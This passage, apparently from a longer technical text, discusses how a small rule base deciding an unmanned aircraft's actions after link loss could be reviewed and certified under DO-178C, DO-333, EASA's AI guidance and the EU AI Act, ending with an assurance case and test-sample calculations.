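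Another approach is to give people reasons an answer might be wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which such counter-explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice more than ordinary explanations did. It proposes showing counter-explanations when a user's trust is high, because the user is then most likely to accept an answer without checking it.

The evidence for independent review is weaker than its popularity might suggest, because the experiments on formal requirements tested people working alone. If two reviewers both tend to approve rules after finding one case that works, they will miss many of the same faults. The second reviewer should therefore have a different task, such as finding a situation in which the aircraft obeys every rule and still hurts someone. Siu and colleagues suggest that experience in auditing or quality assurance might prepare people for this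 better than experience in writing specifications, but they did not test the idea.

They also suggest asking reviewers which of several specifications is valid, instead of whether a particular one is, to counter the tendency to approve. A reviewer could compare the aircraft's rule base with and without R5. The two versions differ in only one of the sixteen situations, the doubtful landing, so the reviewer would have to decide whether the aircraft should land or fly home in that situation.

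## What certification asks for

If the reviewers decide that the aircraft should fly home and the developers delete R5, an aviation authority may still have to accept the evidence for the remaining rules before the aircraft flies. Civil aviation is a good case because its authorities have reviewed software for decades and have described in detail the evidence they want. The older documents assume that people wrote every line of the program, and most of the newer ones are about programs that learn from data. Neither set of documents quite fits a rule base run by an inference engine.

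### Requirements, traceability and coverage

The main standard for software on civil aircraft is DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, which the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE published in 2011. American and European authorities accept it as a way to meet their regulations, and developers of airliner software nearly always follow it, although it isn't a law. The amount of evidence it requires depends on how much harm a software failure could cause.

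| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Code the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually loss of the aircraft | 71 | As for B, plus modified condition/decision coverage |
| B | Hazardous, such as a few serious or fatal injuries | 69 | Every statement, and both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major, such as minor injuries or much more work for the crew | 62 | Every statement |
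| D | Minor | 26 | No set amount |
| E | None | 0 | No set amount |

Developers use the requirements for the aircraft to write high-level requirements for the software, then low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, and then the code. They have to trace every requirement through these stages to code, and every piece of code back to a requirement.

Software designers sometimes add a requirement that traces to nothing above it. DO-178C calls this a derived requirement, and developers must record why it exists and report it to the people who assess the safety of the whole aircraft. R5 might well have been one. If the aircraft's requirements covered landing only on clear sites, R5's author would have had to justify landing on any other, and that justification was missing from the trace. But a hurried author could have traced R5 to a vaguer requirement, such as "end the flight promptly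 when the battery is low", and a reviewer inclined to approve might have accepted the link.

The tests must also come from the requirements. Developers check how thorough these tests are by measuring structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute. If some code never runs, a test or requirement may be missing, or the code may have no purpose. Full coverage doesn't show that the code or the requirements are correct.

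### Covering an engine with two tests

Coverage can be almost meaningless for a rule base. Suppose the developers store the aircraft's original five rules in a table that gives the value each rule requires for each input: "yes", "no" or "any". A small engine works down the table. If a required value is not "any" and differs from the actual value, the rule fails and the engine tries the next one. If the rule does not fail, the engine sends out that rule's action. If every rule fails, the engine continues the mission.

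Two tests are enough to cover this engine completely:

| Link lost | Battery low | Site reported clear | Traffic close | What the engine does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | R4 fails and R5 fires, so the aircraft lands |
| No | No | No | No | All five rules fail, so the mission continues |

The tests execute every statement and produce both outcomes of every decision. They also achieve modified condition/decision coverage, because the engine processes an "any", a matching value and a mismatch. But only R5 has fired. If someone had typed "land" instead of "return home" in R1, the coverage figures would be the same, and two tests could still achieve the same coverage with a table of 500 rules.

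DO-178C treats data that change a program's behaviour, such as configuration tables, as "parameter data items", and developers must show that each element has the correct value. This requirement probably applies to rules too. It works well when somebody can look up the correct value, but less well for rules, because a rule's effect depends on the other rules and their order.

If the developers instead translated the rules into ordinary code, as a chain of "if" and "else if" statements, the coverage measures would apply to the rules themselves. At level A, the measures would also expose the two unnecessary conditions that an anomaly checker finds, because no test can show that R3's "not C" or R1's "not B" makes a difference. The developers would have to remove those conditions or explain why they are there.

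Removing them, however, would turn R3 into "if the battery is low, return home", which is wrong as a general statement and works only because R2 comes first. The code would meet the standard more easily, but a person reading one rule at a time would be more likely to misunderstand it.

### Credit for proof

RTCA published DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, at the same time. It lets developers use proofs to meet objectives they would otherwise meet through review or testing. The notation must have a mathematically defined meaning, and the method must be sound, meaning it never reports that a property holds when it might not. Developers must also state and justify every assumption. For some of the A380's software, Airbus had already proved properties of individual program units instead of testing them.

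If proof replaces testing, structural coverage no longer makes sense, because nobody has run the code. DO-333 asks for four other things:

- The proof of each requirement covers all the conditions under which it applies.
- The set of requirements is complete. It specifies an output for every input condition, and the input conditions for every output.
- No output depends on data that it shouldn't depend on.
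- The program contains no code without a purpose.

The completeness test resembles the search for gaps in a rule base. If the developers treated the five ordered rules and the default as the requirements, the aircraft would pass, even with the doubtful landing.

Proof can't replace all testing. Developers still have to run the program on the actual flight computer, and if they proved something about the source code, they must show that it remains true after compilation. If they rely on a model checker's result without checking it in another way, they may also have to qualify the tool, which means collecting evidence that it works. In a paper for authorities in Asia and the Pacific, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) similarly suggests that an AI tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. By that principle, a language model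 that drafts rules would not need qualification as long as the developers verified every rule without relying on the model.

DO-333 also leaves it to people to check whether a formula means the same as the English requirement. Webster and colleagues' formula for head-on encounters omitted the right turn, but a proof of it could still be sound. A reviewer would have to notice the omission, and the experiments on temporal logic suggest that many would not. The aircraft's system engineers judge whether the English requirement itself is right, following a separate standard, ARP4754.

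### A cockpit assistant at Thales

Engineers at the aerospace company Thales ran into several of these problems when they built an assistant for airline crews, described in *Towards the Deployment of Knowledge Based Systems in Safety-Critical Systems* (De-Grancey and Audouy, 2023). The assistant detects when the destination airport has become unreachable, explains why and suggests alternatives. It uses a general-purpose reasoning engine and an ontology, a set of logical statements about categories and how they are related.

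They first had to show that the knowledge base contained everything the task needed and nothing more. They cut a published aviation ontology from 34,576 statements to 5,989. Choosing what to keep took a lot of expertise in knowledge engineering, which they thought would make the result hard for others to assess.

De-Grancey and Audouy then tested the whole system on situations they had written by hand, some with deliberate contradictions. It always gave the expected answer, and the same answer each time. But they don't consider this enough, because hand-written tests can't cover every situation, and they knew of no tool that would generate contradictory situations automatically. For the most critical tasks, they would prefer a formal demonstration.

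Reasoning time was a more immediate obstacle. Airborne software has to answer within a fixed limit, in this case one second. Each test ran at least 100 times, and for every task except simple queries, the time varied widely and sometimes exceeded the limit, so a logically correct answer may arrive too late to use. This problem comes from the engine and the size of the knowledge base, and reviewing individual statements would not reveal it. The aircraft in the running example avoids it because, with R5 deleted, its four rules contain seven conditions, so the engine needs at most seven checks to reach a decision.

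### Explanations for engineers and for operators

DO-178C does not require explanations of individual decisions, because engineers can trace the code to its requirements. They can't do this with a neural network, so EASA includes explanations in its guidance on AI. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024) distinguishes two audiences. Developers, authorities and accident investigators need to understand how the system works and why it behaved as it did. Operators, such as pilots, need explanations they can use while the system is running.

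| | Developers, authorities and investigators | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Identify who needs explanations, and for what purpose | Identify which outputs need an explanation |
| Content | Document the explanation methods, and give a level of confidence in the output | Make explanations clear, suited to the task and the person's expertise, and good enough for judging the decision |
| Timing | Record the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards | Allow for the urgency of the situation, and give more detail on request |
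| Checks | Monitor whether inputs, outputs and confidence stay within their limits | Make sure the explanation is valid, and train people to respond to warnings |

A rule-based system would easily meet some of these objectives. For example, its trace is already a record for investigators. It is harder to give operators enough explanation to judge the decision, since the trace of the doubtful landing doesn't mention the site. The developers would have to decide what to display based on what the operator needs.

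Another practical difficulty is that the aircraft can't send the operator an explanation of the doubtful landing, because the landing happens only when the link is lost. R1 has the same limitation. The recorded trace helps only afterwards, so the operator has to learn beforehand, through training and planning, what the aircraft will do without a link.

### Where Europe's AI rules stand

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to EASA's announcement, reproduced in Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning, in which a program learns from labelled or unlabelled examples. EASA left reinforcement learning, knowledge-based technologies, and hybrid and generative systems for a later extension. The proposal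 also covers only systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and an unmanned aircraft that has lost its link does neither.

A second proposal may not fill the gap. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that EASA planned it for 2026. The second proposal is meant to apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation. The terms of reference for this work, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on Issue 02, which predates the guidance on knowledge-based AI. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported that comments on the first proposal closed in March and that by 10 September EASA had published neither its responses nor the second proposal.

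The guidance is further along than the rules. On 3 June 2026 EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which includes reasoning from explicit rules) and advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. The description of advanced automation would fit the aircraft. But a concept paper isn't binding, and EASA says this one is not yet definitive guidance.

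The industry standard is also unfinished, and it too is about machine learning. EUROCAE and the American engineering society SAE are writing it jointly, as ED-324 and ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments in August 2025 on a draft whose title referred to products "implementing AI". The title in EUROCAE's current work programme, *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, refers to systems "implemented with Machine Learning". The standard has a target date of 31 December 2026, and three supporting reports are due in June 2027. One of those reports is about reinforcement learning, but none of the listed titles mentions knowledge-based systems.

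### Hand-written rules and knowledge-based AI

Issue 03 separates knowledge-based AI from traditional rule-based programs. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the paper's opening chapters, people write every rule of a traditional program into the code, and engineers can trace each one. A knowledge-based system instead has a reasoning engine that draws its own inferences from a store of knowledge, and EASA considers this a reason for new oversight.

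For such systems, the concept paper shifts the focus from the code to the knowledge. According to mefby, developers have to show that the knowledge base is correct, complete and representative of the conditions in which the system will operate. They follow one sequence of steps for the knowledge and another for the implementation, which presumably includes the engine. There are again two kinds of explanation, one for operators and one for engineers, certifiers and investigators.

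EASA accepts that a learning or reasoning system has too many possible inputs for anyone to check everything it might do. EASA therefore relies heavily on the operational domain, a precise description of the conditions the system is built to handle. Where engineers can't trace an output to a requirement, they can at least show that it occurred within those declared conditions.

This substitute may be necessary for a large system with long chains of inference, but for a small rule base it would be worse than what it replaces. The aircraft's rules are supposed to work when the link is lost and the battery is low, so the doubtful landing falls inside the domain. Tracing R5 to a requirement is a much better way to find it. There are only sixteen situations, so the developers can also check every one.

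It isn't obvious which side of the line the aircraft falls on, because its rules could be a chain of "if" statements in the code or facts and rules for an engine such as CLIPS. It would behave the same way in all sixteen situations with either version, but the first looks like a traditional program and the second looks more like knowledge-based AI. EASA slides published by ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, list expert systems and inference engines among the knowledge-based approaches. It might be more useful to divide systems by whether the engineers can list all the conclusions the rules can produce. They can for the aircraft, however they implement it, but they couldn't for the Thales assistant.

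The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction. It defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. According to the introductory text, this excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". But the same passage includes approaches that infer from encoded knowledge.

The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition are also not binding. They include early expert systems for medical diagnosis, which would make MYCIN an AI system under the Act. They exclude basic data processing that follows fixed instructions and some programs that seem at least as sophisticated as MYCIN, such as a chess program that searches through moves and scores positions with hand-written rules of thumb. According to the guidelines, each case needs its own assessment.

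The aircraft's rules probably fall outside the definition, since people wrote all of them and the engine only selects one. If a neural network supplies the report about the landing site, the network is AI, so the aircraft contains an AI system. Either way, the Act affects aviation mostly indirectly. Article 108 amends EU aviation law so that future aviation rules on AI take the Act's requirements into account. A rule base outside the definition would still have to meet the ordinary requirements for aviation software, which are very demanding at the higher levels.

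### An assurance case for the repaired aircraft

DO-178C specifies what evidence developers should produce but mostly does not explain why that evidence is enough. An assurance case makes that argument explicit. It starts with a claim about a system in a particular use, divides that claim into smaller ones, and gives the evidence and assumptions for each. This helps when no standard quite fits, because the certification authority can examine the argument itself.

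Developers can also write a safety case to defend a conclusion they have already reached. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, and that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway.

The unmanned aircraft might need less evidence than an airliner. In Europe it would probably fly in the "specific" category, which covers drone operations that need a risk-based authorization. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-356* (2026) presents a draft standard for software in this category. The draft sets minimum development processes but does not prescribe detailed methods.

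The top claim might be that the aircraft is acceptably safe for people on the ground when it flies its approved missions without R5. The engine now checks R4, R2, R3 and R1 in that order.

| Claim | Evidence | What remains an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Flying home is better than landing on ground that nobody has reported clear | A written reason, and the actions pilots chose in all sixteen situations before they saw the rules' actions | The pilots don't share a blind spot |
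| Every situation leads to exactly one action | An anomaly check of all sixteen | The four inputs include everything that should affect the decision |
| The rules never land the aircraft unless the site is reported clear | A proof: only R2 lands the aircraft, and it requires C | None about the rules, but the proof takes C as given |
| The program on board follows the rules | Traceability, sixteen tests on the flight computer, and a check that its rule table is the approved one | The computer works in flight as it did in the tests |
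| The aircraft gets home or lands before the battery is empty | A calculation or proof using a model of wind, distance and traffic, with battery tests | The flight stays within the model, and the report about the site doesn't keep changing |
| A site reported clear is clear | Tests of the camera and its network | The test sites resemble those the aircraft will meet |

The sixteen tests are enough only if the four inputs alone determine the program's decision. If the decision also depended on earlier ones, the same inputs could lead to different actions. DO-333's check for unintended dependence on data would settle this, and a code review might too in a program this small. Traces do little to support these claims, but they let investigators find out later which claim failed.

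The claim about the battery isn't ready to submit, because a site report that keeps changing can still prevent the aircraft from landing. The developers could make the aircraft finish any landing it has nearly completed, but then it might land on somebody who has just walked onto the site. They have to choose a rule for this situation and repeat the proof. Until they do, the assurance case should list the claim as unsupported.

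They can turn some of the other assumptions into operating limits. In the earlier example, the low-battery warning left 600 seconds of flight at an airspeed of 15 metres per second. Suppose the operator allows for a headwind of 8 metres per second and 120 seconds of evading traffic. The aircraft can then cover (600 − 120) × (15 − 8) = 3,360 metres towards home, so limiting it to 3.3 kilometres from home leaves a small margin. The operator still has to trust the wind forecast, but an inspector can check whether a flight stayed within the limit.

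The network's report on whether the landing site is safe is the hardest claim to support. Suppose the authority allows one landing on an unsafe site per million flights. With the made-up rates used earlier, the battery runs low on 1 flight in 100, and the site is unsafe on 30% of those flights. The network may therefore misreport at most 1 unsafe site in 3,000. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would need about 9,000 different unsafe sites with no errors, or about 14,200 if the network made one error.

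The authority and the operator might find it easier to change the operation. If the aircraft flew only over fenced land where 1% of sites were unsafe, the network could misreport 1 unsafe site in 100, and about 300 error-free test sites would be enough. The operator would then need evidence that the fences keep people out.
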